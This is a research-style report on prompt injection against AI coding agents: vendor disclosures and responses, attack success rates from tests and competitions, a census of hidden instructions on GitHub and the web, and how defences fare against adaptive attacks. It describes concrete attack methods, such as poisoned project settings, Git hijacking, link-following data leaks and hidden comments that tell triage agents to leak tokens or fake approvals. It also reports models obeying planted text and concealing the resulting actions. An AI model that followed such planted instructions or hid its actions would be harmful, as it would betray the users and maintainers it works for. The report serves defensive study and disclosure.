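In August 2025 Rehberger set out to publish one report a day under the title The Month of AI Bugs. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises the first fifteen, which covered ten products, including ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor and Google's coding agent Jules. The series included the leak through Claude Code's network commands and the Copilot flaw that switched off approval prompts.

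Most of the attacks combined an injection with an ordinary design mistake. ChatGPT and Codex trusted whole groups of Microsoft cloud addresses, even though anyone can rent storage or a server there and record what arrives. The coding agent Amp could edit its own settings to permit more commands. Devin, an agent that works on programming tasks unattended, had no protection against injected commands. Rehberger, who spent $500 testing Devin, also found several ways to make it leak secrets and a tool that could open the machine to connections from the internet.

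Vendors' response times varied. The fix for Claude Code took eleven days, and the one for Copilot took more than a month. Amp's developers had fixed their flaw by the time it was published. Other vendors had released no fix when Rehberger's deadline of 90 or 120 days passed, and he published those flaws so that users could protect themselves.

Willison calls the number of unfixed flaws alarming but does not give a count. He suggests that the flaws vendors left were mostly those they could not fix without making the tool much less useful. For example, an agent that must install packages and read documentation needs some network access, which an attacker can also use. This explains the delay but does not fully excuse it, because a vendor can still warn users or turn the risky feature off by default.

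Google's handling of Antigravity later in 2025 fits this explanation. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, quotes a researcher who had reported a data leak through images, and whose report Google had marked as "intended behavior". Google also listed data theft and code execution through injection as known issues that it was working to fix, which made further reports ineligible for a bounty. But when Pillar Security reported on 6 January 2026 that an injection could get around Antigravity's Secure Mode, Google patched the flaw by 28 February and paid a bounty, according to CyberScoop. This flaw was much harder to call intended because it defeated a protection that Google explicitly offered.

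### Cymulate's five reports

The security company Cymulate reported similar flaws to five vendors in early 2026, which makes their responses easier to compare. *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) describes two problems. The first is that when a tool tries to run Git by name, without giving its location, Windows may look in the current project folder before the folders where it keeps trusted programs. A project that contains a file with Git's name can then make the tool run that file. The second, already seen in Copilot and Cursor, is that an agent can write a settings file that the editor later applies.

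| Product | What could happen | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro (AWS) | The agent writes a settings file, and its command runs when the project next opens | Fixed in version 0.11, with a CVE |
| Cursor's command-line agent | The agent saves a disguised program, which Cursor runs after a restart | Closed after eight days |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | A program in the project runs before the trust dialog appears | Confirmed and paid a bounty, but rated low |
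| Codex desktop app | A program in the project runs when the folder opens | Closed as not applicable |
| Gemini CLI | A program in the project runs at startup | Accepted as valid, with no patch at publication |

Cymulate sells software that simulates these attacks, so it benefits if customers believe that vendors neglect such attacks. AWS's bulletin confirms the flaw that Cymulate described in Kiro and thanks the company. Cursor's and OpenAI's explanations are available only from Cymulate. Cursor reportedly said that findings that require a malicious program "lack an attack vector", and OpenAI reportedly said that an attacker who can replace Git remotely already has access to the system.

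OpenAI's answer is weak because Cymulate's attack only needs the malicious file to be inside a project that somebody downloads. The answer would be right if the attacker had to replace the installed copy of Git. Cursor's answer is weaker, because its agent could create the malicious program itself after reading planted text, and it showed the user only what looked like a text file. The attack works on Copilot, Codex and Gemini CLI without any injection, so these cases are closer to the old problem of malicious software projects.

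AWS has since treated this Windows problem as a vulnerability too. In August 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-18656 & CVE-2026-18657* (2026) announced fixes for Kiro after reports from other researchers. Two vendors can evidently disagree about nearly the same behaviour, with one publishing a CVE and the other closing the report.

Kalendarov and colleagues write that AWS assigned CVE-2026-10591 after they published their research and coordinated with its security team. The bulletin appeared on 2 June, 120 days after their report. Publicity may have sped up AWS's response, but the order of events alone doesn't prove it.

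### Does trusting a folder settle the matter?

Vendors often reply to reports of these weaknesses that the user accepted the risk. GitHub calls this shared responsibility and says that "cloning is an act of trust", because Git and build tools have always run scripts from the projects people download. It applies the same reasoning to prompt injection through content that a user gives to an AI tool. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that they are responsible for reviewing commands before approving them.

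A dispute over Claude Code in spring 2026 tested this position. *TrustFall* (Sergey, 2026) reports a finding by Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa AI that a downloaded project can define an MCP server and include settings that approve it in advance. As soon as the developer accepts the trust dialog, the server starts as a program with all the developer's permissions, before the model does anything. Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and Copilot CLI also start such servers once the developer accepts.

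Anthropic declined the report. It regards the trust dialog as the security boundary, so running a program counts as a vulnerability only if it happens before the user accepts. The rule is clear, and Anthropic had followed it in October 2025 when it fixed a flaw that started servers before the user had accepted. By the same standard, the Copilot CLI flaw that GitHub rated low is a vulnerability, because the program ran before the user had accepted anything.

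Adversa accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there but argues that users do not know what they are agreeing to. Earlier versions of the dialog warned that a project's MCP configuration could run code, and let the user trust the folder without enabling that configuration. The newer dialog asks whether the user trusts the project and mentions reading, editing and executing files "here", although an MCP server can read files anywhere on the machine. Gemini CLI lists the servers it is about to start, so a more informative dialog is possible.

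The consent argument also has limits that a better-worded dialog would not remove. Claude Code shows no dialog in a CI workflow, and on a developer's machine a single approval covers whatever the agent reads later. GitHub's claim that users have already decided to trust the content seems wrong for people who opened a project to find out whether to trust it.

The dispute is also about publication. The Next Web reports the researchers' argument that vulnerability scanners will not flag an old version without a CVE, and that security teams have nothing to track without an advisory. People who pin a CI workflow to a particular version are especially exposed, because pinning turns off automatic updates.

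A CVE is useful when a vendor has changed its product in response to a report and some users still run the old version. The advisory in Miggo's *CVE-2025-59536* tells Claude Code users who update manually to install the latest release, though it notes that those on the standard update channel had already received the fix. Vendors can argue, with some justification, that most users update automatically, and that a CVE is of little use when no repaired version exists or when the weakness belongs to every language model.

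A flaw can also receive a CVE even if it works only after the user has trusted the project. AWS's *CVE-2026-5429* (2026) describes such a flaw in Kiro, which AWS published and fixed. Much of the disagreement would disappear if vendors decided separately whether a report deserves a bounty and whether users need to hear about it. They could keep their strict bounty rules and still publish an advisory for every security change. For behaviour they do not intend to change soon, they could at least publish a list like Google's for Antigravity, so that users know what they are accepting.

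When a vendor issues no such notice and leaves the risk to users, researchers tend to publish the weakness themselves. PromptArmor disclosed an attack that steals files from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Its reason was that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and told users to keep sensitive files away from the agent, while encouraging them to let it organise their desktops. VentureBeat counts four disclosures to Anthropic, including TrustFall, after which researchers said they could still exploit the underlying trust model.

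### Closing a route or removing the authority

Many repairs, like the first patches for Copilot and Cursor, close one route but leave the agent with the authority that made the attack harmful. Claude Code's handling of project settings is another example. Sergey lists four findings from about six months, all of which relied on settings included in a downloaded project.

| Finding | What the project's settings could do | Anthropic's response |
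|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 | Start MCP servers before the trust dialog | Delayed the servers until after the dialog |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Redirect Claude Code's traffic to an attacker | Stopped accepting that setting from projects |
| CVE-2026-33068 | Skip the trust dialog | Stopped accepting that setting from projects |
| TrustFall | Start MCP servers after the dialog without naming them | Declined |

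Adversa instead proposes a general rule that Claude Code should ignore any project setting that can cause programs to run, and accept such settings only from the user's or the company's own configuration. No setting in a stranger's project could then grant that project permissions. But teams that share these settings through a project would have to approve them on each machine.

AWS partly fixed Kiro by requiring the agent to get approval before it changes files that can trigger commands, however an attacker words the injection. The protection depends on AWS identifying every such file and on the developer refusing bad requests.

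A single exception can defeat a rule that limits what a model may do. Claude's tool for fetching web pages could open only addresses that the user had supplied or a search had returned, which stopped an injected model from putting stolen data into an address it made up. But the tool also accepted links found on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, so that Claude spelled out the user's name by choosing which links to follow. Anthropic removed the exception, so Claude could no longer follow links from fetched pages.

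Salesforce made both types of repair after Noma Security found a leak in Agentforce in 2025. The platform allowed images from a web domain whose registration had expired, and the researchers bought the domain and received customer data there. Salesforce first corrected its list of permitted domains, which closed that route. It then blocked the agent from producing links to any untrusted address.

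Closing the route an attack used is usually faster than a broader fix and disrupts fewer users, so it is often the right first response to a published attack. Anthropic seems to recognise that this is not enough for Claude Code. In its May 2026 bounty policy, it says it is working on a "more holistic fix" for commands that get past the approval prompt, and warns researchers that it will probably close new reports of this type as duplicates in the meantime.

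Users can reduce an agent's authority themselves when a vendor does not. In one attack on Antigravity, the editor's file tools blocked access to a protected credentials file, but the model read it through the command line. Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little even if the agent gets around such a block.

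## How often the attacks succeed and how often they occur

Severity scores rate the damage an injection could do. A developer who connects an agent to untrusted text also needs to know how often models follow planted instructions and how often people plant them. Researchers study the first by running test attacks on agents, and the second by searching public text for real attempts. In one test of code editors, up to 84% of attacks succeeded, but a search of GitHub found one attack in about 3.3 million items.

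### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is an average over many attempts, so a low one can mislead when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. Independence is a strong assumption, though. An average of 1% could also describe a hundred agents of which one always obeys and ninety-nine never do. An attacker who picked one of these agents at random and tried 100 times would still have only a 1% chance.

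Real models fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how an Anthropic model from late 2025 performed on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The middle column below applies the formula to the first measurement.

| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

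The formula's prediction is nearly right for ten attempts but much too high for 100, presumably because some attacks fail almost every time they are tried. Repeated attempts still raised the success rate from about one in twenty to nearly two in three.

### Code editors in 2025

The figure of 84% comes from *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which used a program called AIShellJack to test Cursor and GitHub Copilot with models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers wrote 314 instructions to run harmful commands, covering 70 techniques from MITRE's catalogue of attack methods, and added them to rule files from a popular public collection. They paired these files with small GitHub projects of a matching kind. The editor then worked on an ordinary programming task while AIShellJack recorded which commands the editor ran. Success rates ranged from 41% to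 84%.

The attacks were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the editor's responses, so a determined attacker might have done better. But the test also favoured the attacker, because the injected text sat in rule files, which assistants treat as standing instructions, and because Liu and colleagues assumed that developers had let the editor run commands without asking, as many did. The result is good evidence of how exposed those developers were in mid-2025, but vendors have since replaced the models, so it should not be used as a current rate.

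### A public competition

In late 2025 Gray Swan held a three-week competition, sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies, with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models.

Each scenario put an agent partway through an ordinary task, such as fixing a bug or checking email. Participants wrote the text for one place an outsider could plausibly control, such as a code comment or a pull request description. An attack succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action and then gave the user a final answer that did not reveal it. Participants saw how the agent responded and could revise their text as often as they liked, so these attacks were adaptive in a way that AIShellJack's were not.

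They succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. Coding agents had the lowest rate, at 2.51%, compared with 3.13% for agents that operate a screen and 4.82% for agents that use other tools. By model, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write the paper, but participants did not know which model they were attacking.

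The headline rates depend heavily on what the team counted. Participants asked for a verdict on only 67,634 attempts, usually after some unsuccessful drafts. Dividing by that number would have given an overall rate of 12.8%. The requirement to hide the attack also lowered the rates, although an attacker who has already copied a password may not care whether the victim finds out. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also passed the concealment test.

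Only 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded, but participants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes against every model kept accumulating at a fairly steady pace, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A benchmark made of attacks on weak models can therefore make a strong model look almost immune. The replay also included Gemini 3 Pro, which followed 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

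Participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, advantages that real attackers seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An attacker who could continue over several turns, or who didn't need to stay hidden, might succeed more often.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, Gray Swan had repeated the competition five times by August 2026. Gray Swan has also organised a bounty for attacks on production agent harnesses. The bounty should give a better idea of the risk to users, because a finished product may block a tool call that the model attempts.

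### Figures from system cards

Vendors publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The table gives figures for several Claude models from 2026. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, the coding figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from Digital Applied (2026), and the rest come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

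| Model | Type of test | Amount of testing | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general benchmark | 15 attempts | 5.5% |
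| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general benchmark | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Web browsing | 129 scenarios | 0% |

Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded far more often in some settings than in others. The model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but an attacker with 200 tries at a screen-operating agent usually got through. With Anthropic's additional safeguards, the success rate over 200 tries was still 57.1%. A company that looked only at the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the same model control a desktop.

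Comparisons of attack success rates are most reliable within a single test. Opus 4.8 has a higher rate for coding than the older Opus 4.6, but the difference may come from harder scenarios or better attacks. The drops from 2.09% to 0.41% and from 5.5% to 2.0% are more informative because each pair of models faced the same kind of test. Both suggest real progress within a few months.

The 0% for web browsing is encouraging but does not prove immunity. If each of the 129 scenarios counts as one independent trial, the 95% interval for the true success rate, calculated as it was earlier for GitInject, extends up to 2.9%. The scenarios also include only attacks that people had thought of by then.

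*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later system card, reports a further improvement against indirect injection. It also lists a relative weakness: Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify, and planted text often includes such claims. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, so the figures in the table describe older models.

Comparisons between vendors become outdated just as quickly. The Decoder reported attack success rates as high as 92% against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on the Gray Swan benchmark also used to test Opus 4.5. Google and OpenAI have since replaced both models.

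### A census of hidden text on GitHub

None of these tests measures how often people attack coding agents in practice. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, looked for real attempts in about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments. About two-thirds of these came from a complete collection of the public issues and pull requests opened between June and September 2026. The rest came from GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity, and went back to August 2025.

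They searched for text that GitHub does not display but that an agent receives, which on these pages meant HTML comments. They had first searched one month of material for typical phrases, but 116 of the 123 matches were false alarms, many of them from people discussing or testing prompt injection. Searching for hidden text avoids much of this problem, though most hidden text is harmless too. They then narrowed the search in several steps.

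1. About 4.9 million items contained hidden text once software had removed routine markers left by automated tools.
2. A fast language model flagged 34,448 of these items as possible instructions to an AI, and a stronger model kept 13,141.
3. In 7,890 of those, all the hidden text came from a form that the project gives to everyone who opens an issue or pull request, so the person who posted the item had not written it.
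4. People reviewed the remaining 5,251 items one by one and confirmed 2,281 as text aimed at AI agents.

The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the reviewed items as attacks, but manual reviewers confirmed only 32 of them. They found another 11 attacks among items that the model had put in a different category. An automated count would therefore have been more than twenty times the confirmed total of 43, and would still have missed about a quarter of the real attacks.

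| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A project instructs or coordinates its own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Someone steers what an agent writes | 374 | 16% |
| A project restricts, identifies or traps agents | 345 | 15% |
| Someone attacks another party's agent | 43 | 2% |

Nakibly and Babo work at Radware, which sells security products and would gain more from alarming results. This makes the small number of attacks they report more believable.

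### Whom the attackers targeted

Of the 43 attacks, 19 were meant to steal secrets, such as a workflow's access token. Another 16 were meant to make an agent do something else for the attacker's benefit, and 8 were meant to falsify an agent's decision, for example by telling a triage agent that a maintainer had already approved the issue.

One account made eleven of the sixteen attacks in the middle group by filing the same issue in eleven of its own repositories on a single day in June. Any agent trying to fix the supposed problem would first have to star the account's other projects, which would make them look popular. Excluding these eleven attacks, 32 remain, and 59% of them attempted to steal secrets.

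Another attack in that group involved a small game on the chat service Discord. The game's owner lets a coding agent build features that players request. One player asked for a new command and added, in text that GitHub did not display, that using it should also award that player a million points. The player told the agent to keep this secret during review.

Many attackers chose their targets carefully. Twenty-four attacks addressed a specific agent that the project ran, most often one that triages issues. Nineteen were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, which an outsider could learn only by reading the project's workflow files. One issue in the Gemini CLI repository looked like an ordinary bug report, but its hidden text told the project's duplicate-finding agent to copy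 an access token to a place where a later step might publish it.

Some of these attackers were probably security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to show that an attack works, and the median account was 2.8 years old, so most were not throwaway accounts. Nakibly and Babo excluded clearly labelled, harmless tests but kept any that could have received real secrets. That choice is reasonable from a victim's point of view, but the number of criminals behind the 43 attacks is therefore unknown and may be small.

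Attack text also stays online for a long time. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online unchanged, and only one of the attacked projects had removed the item containing the attack. Closing an issue leaves its text in place, so an agent that searches old issues can still read it.

README files, which a project's own maintainers write, contained even fewer attacks. Nakibly and Babo found attacks in the READMEs of four of the two million most popular repositories, with two texts each appearing twice. One was an instruction for any language model reading the page to buy a cryptocurrency token. A further 250,000 READMEs from new repositories contained none.

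### Projects that instruct their own agents

The most common use of hidden text, which Nakibly and Babo had not expected, was to coordinate a project's own AI agents. Projects that run several agents use hidden comments to divide the work. In one project, an agent claims an issue by posting a hidden comment, waiting eight seconds and rereading the thread, and the agent with the earliest claim takes the issue. In other projects, a maintainer might leave a hidden note for the AI reviewer. Owners, members and other project leaders wrote 94% of these messages.

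This practice grew quickly between June and September 2026, from 1.9 to 10.1 items per million new issues and pull requests, and the number of projects doing it rose from 11 to 69. Attacks showed no such growth. Their monthly counts were 15, 5, 8 and 4, and the single account's eleven issues make up most of the June count. The rapid growth in hidden instructions on GitHub therefore came mostly from friendly ones.

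The friendly messages could still create a new weakness, because anyone who can comment on a public issue can type the same text, and an agent that does not check who wrote it may obey a forgery. The messages most worth forging are those that record an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check, and 47 of these appeared across ten projects. Nakibly and Babo did not examine whether the agents check who wrote a message, and they found no attacker who had copied a project's real format.

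Most of the texts in the other two groups are routine instructions. Some projects tell contributors' agents to leave certain sections for a person to fill in, or to state which model they are. Among the texts that steer an agent's writing, 43 ask an AI reviewer to write in Japanese.

### Would the real attacks have worked?

The census counts only attempts. To estimate how many might have worked, Nakibly and Babo gave each of the 43 items to five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model acted as the kind of agent the attacker had targeted, with imitation tools that recorded its requests without carrying them out. They also tested every item without its hidden text, to check whether that text had caused any harmful action.

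| Model | Attacks it followed (of 43) | Runs with no answer | Runs in which it pointed out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, followed eight of the attacks (19%), one of them only in part. Seven of the eight targeted triage agents. The model followed half of the attempts to falsify a decision but only four of the nineteen attempts to steal secrets, perhaps because changing a label looks more like normal triage than printing a password does. Projects have good reason to choose a small, cheap model for an agent that reads every new issue, so the weakest model in the test may also be the most likely to encounter an attack.

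Opus returned no answer for more than half of the items, which stopped the attack but also left the real task undone. An attacker who only wanted to keep a triage agent from processing an issue could exploit this.

Each model gave just one response to each item, and the instructions only approximated those of the real projects. An attack that needed several steps might have succeeded later, and a real harness might have blocked some of the tool calls that Luna requested.

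### Injections on the open web

Websites also contain planted instructions, usually for different reasons. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 typical phrases and checked the matches by hand or in groups. They found 12,075 injections on 285 of the nearly 25 million sites searched. Two other search services brought the total to about 15,400.

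Nakibly and Babo put the web's rate at roughly 13 injections per million pages, close to the 16 per million items they found on GitHub. They calculated the web rate by dividing the combined total of injections by the number of Common Crawl pages alone. Counting only the injections found in Common Crawl gives about 10 per million. The two studies also used different search methods, one looking for phrases and the other for hidden text, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence.

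Of the injections found in Common Crawl, site operators had placed about 81% on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that other people had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in user comments. Across the full collection, about 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 to promote someone's reputation. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. A site owner who wants to disrupt an unwelcome scraper is not attacking developers, but the injection could still disrupt a coding agent that reads the page for documentation.

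Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise pages containing such text. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, which helps a model distinguish a heading from a stray comment, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

According to Nakibly and Babo, Google's threat intelligence team also used Common Crawl data and reported a similar mix of purposes in April 2026. The team found that malicious attempts increased between late 2025 and early 2026. This is the clearest sign of growth in real attacks, but it concerns web pages in general, not text aimed at coding agents.

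### Why test results and field counts differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing how often attacks succeed with how often they occur. Every input in a test is an attack, whereas almost every issue on GitHub is genuine. Dziemian and colleagues warn that even a low success rate is a meaningful risk for agents that process thousands of outside inputs a day. That would be true if many of those inputs were attacks, but at GitHub's average of one attack in 3.3 million items, an agent that read a thousand items a day would encounter one about every nine years.

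However, the frequency of attacks varies widely between projects. The Gemini CLI repository alone received four of the attacks in less than six months. Maintainers of a well-known project with a public triage agent should expect attempts, but an obscure project may never receive any.

The attacks in the tests were also stronger. Participants in the Gray Swan competition made an average of 585 attempts each and saw how the agent responded to every one. Most attackers in the census posted a text only once or twice. Their failure against four recent models is consistent with the competition's low but nonzero success rates. If each attack had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be about an 18% chance that all 172 attempts (43 against each model) failed.

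Differences between models widen the gap further. AIShellJack's 84% rate comes from mid-2025 models, while Nakibly and Babo used models that were current in late 2026. Model age is not the only factor, since GPT-5.6 Luna was also current.

The text also reached the models by different routes. AIShellJack used rule files, which carried more authority than pull request descriptions in the GitInject tests. The census excluded agent instruction files, code and commit messages, so it measured attempts through routes that recent models resist comparatively well. Nobody has counted poisoned rule files on a similar scale.

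The census also has gaps, all of which make the true number of attacks higher than 43. The language models that filtered the text may have missed some attacks, and reviewers could not recover what the models had discarded. Comments came only from GH Archive, which by August 2026 held about 2% of the issues in the complete collection. The search did not cover private repositories, error reports or company forms.

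The most serious gap in the census may be that it searched only hidden text. An attacker who expects the agent to read an issue before any person does doesn't need to hide the instructions. The census would therefore have missed instructions in a visible title, which Guan used against Claude Code Security Review and the outsider may have used in the Cline incident.

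## Defences and what each one stops

Each defence against prompt injection acts at one of the four steps of an attack. Detectors act as the hostile text arrives, while marking and training make the model less likely to follow it. Controls on tools restrict what the model can do if it does follow the text, and sandboxes and short-lived credentials reduce the damage. Detectors, marking and training work only if some model treats the hostile text differently from the user's request, whereas controls on tools and limits on damage can work even if no model does.

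### Detectors

A detector is usually a small model that reads incoming text and blocks anything that resembles an injection. A company can add one without retraining its main model, but the detector covers only the places where the company installs it. Wu and colleagues note that a filter on the user's request does not check text the agent reads later in project files or tool output.

The crudest detectors look for known phrases. David C advises caution about them because there are endless ways to reword an attack. Trained classifiers recognise more variants, but on public text, where attacks are rare, they also need a very low rate of false alarms. Nakibly and Babo found about one attack in 3.3 million items on GitHub. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged one genuine item in a thousand would raise

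3,300,000 × 0.001 = 3,300

false alarms for each real attack. A project that receives ten issues a day would hardly notice, since it would get one false alarm every hundred days or so. A company that scanned millions of items would have to ignore most of its alerts.

### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, which Microsoft used in its Azure DevOps server, marks outside text so that the model can recognise it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes several versions. In the simplest, the harness puts a symbol before and after the outside text, and the system prompt tells the model never to obey anything between the symbols. Another version, datamarking, inserts a special token throughout the text.

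Google tested a variant that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in phrases typical of injections, and the model's summaries stayed mostly as good as before. The markers therefore seem to disrupt familiar attacks more than they help the model recognise which text is data. Google expected the method to work poorly in some languages.

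Marking takes little effort and no retraining, so it is worth having. But the harness has to mark every source, and Microsoft's server did not mark pull request descriptions.

### Training models to rank their sources

Developers can also train a model to prioritise instructions by their source. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, ranked the operator's system message above the user's message, and the user's message above the output of tools. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if lower-ranked text were absent when it conflicted with higher-ranked text, and to follow both when they were compatible, such as a request for a poem and a request to write it in Spanish. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as a conflict.

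The training improved defence by 63% against attacks that extract the system prompt. It made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, although the training data contained no examples of them. But it also caused the model to refuse some harmless requests.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking as a formal rule. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions from source i, in the order system, developer, user, tool. Then

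Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response remains, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Each source of instructions can narrow the options that higher-ranked sources leave open, and the model ignores any source whose instructions would leave none. Taken literally, this rule only resolves conflicts between instructions. If a developer asks for a bug fix, a planted instruction to also post a comment does not conflict with that request, because the developer has not forbidden the agent from posting one. The model still has to infer that the developer would object.

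Training on this team's dataset raised GPT-5 Mini's resistance to adaptive attacks by human testers from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model became slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) changes the format of the model's input as well as its training. It puts the prompt and the data in separate channels, as a parameterised query does. Software in front of the model marks the channels with reserved tokens and deletes imitations of those tokens from the data. Training on examples with stray instructions in the data channel teaches the model to ignore such instructions. With this defence, handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. An optimiser with access to the model's internals still succeeded 58% of the time against a Llama model, down from 97%.

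SecAlign, which Shilov and colleagues compared with their attention gates, trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that does the user's task over the one that does the attacker's. *SecAlign* (2024) points out that this requires no human labelling, because the position of an instruction determines which answer is right.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that SecAlign had a serious side effect on agents. On AgentDojo, a simulated benchmark, it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that a Llama model completed from 59.8% to 6.2%. The training examples had always placed the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, which was often the user's own request.

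The revised method, Meta-SecAlign, puts about half of the injections at the beginning and trains the model on answers it wrote itself. The Llama model trained this way completed 84.5% of the tasks, and fixed attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time. It completed more tasks than the undefended model, which the team could not fully explain, and three other models showed no such gain.

### How the defences did against adaptive attacks

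Most of these low success rates came from attacks that did not adjust to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences with attacks that adjusted to each one. Their automated attacks repeatedly propose texts, score the defended system's responses and revise the most promising attempts. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

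| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in a data channel | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's task | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
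| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. The study's jailbreak defences did no better.

Many of the texts that got past detectors looked like routine office rules, so a filter strict enough to block them would also have blocked many genuine messages. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and assumes that any tool call made in both runs came from planted text. Attackers got around it with text that caused the call only when the user's request was present.

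The tests favoured attackers, who had ample computing power, many attempts, and access to how confident a detector was in each verdict. The team tested each defence on its own benchmark, so the table does not rank them. Nasr and colleagues still recommend using detectors as one layer of protection because detectors stop unsophisticated attacks. But even when several detectors were combined, the attacks got past the model and all of the detectors together.

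Across a selection of scenarios, the human participants together found a working attack for every scenario, while the automated search found one for 69% of them.

### Training against stronger attacks

Since then, developers have trained models on attacks that improve during training. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, blame Meta-SecAlign's weakness partly on easy practice attacks and partly on its training objective. Apart from a scaling factor, the objective tries to increase this margin:

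margin = log [P(safe) ÷ P(unsafe)] − log [P₀(safe) ÷ P₀(unsafe)]

P is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and P₀ is the probability that the original, undefended model gives it. Meta-SecAlign calculates both from text that contains an injection. Suppose the original model is nine times as likely to give the unsafe answer as the safe one. Once the model in training is equally likely to give either, the margin is already log 9, so the training signal weakens even though the model would still follow the injection half the time.

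SecPO calculates the second term from the same text without the injection. The original model might favour the safe answer by 99 to one on that text. If the model being trained gives the two answers even odds, the margin is then −log 99, so training continues to push it towards the safe answer.

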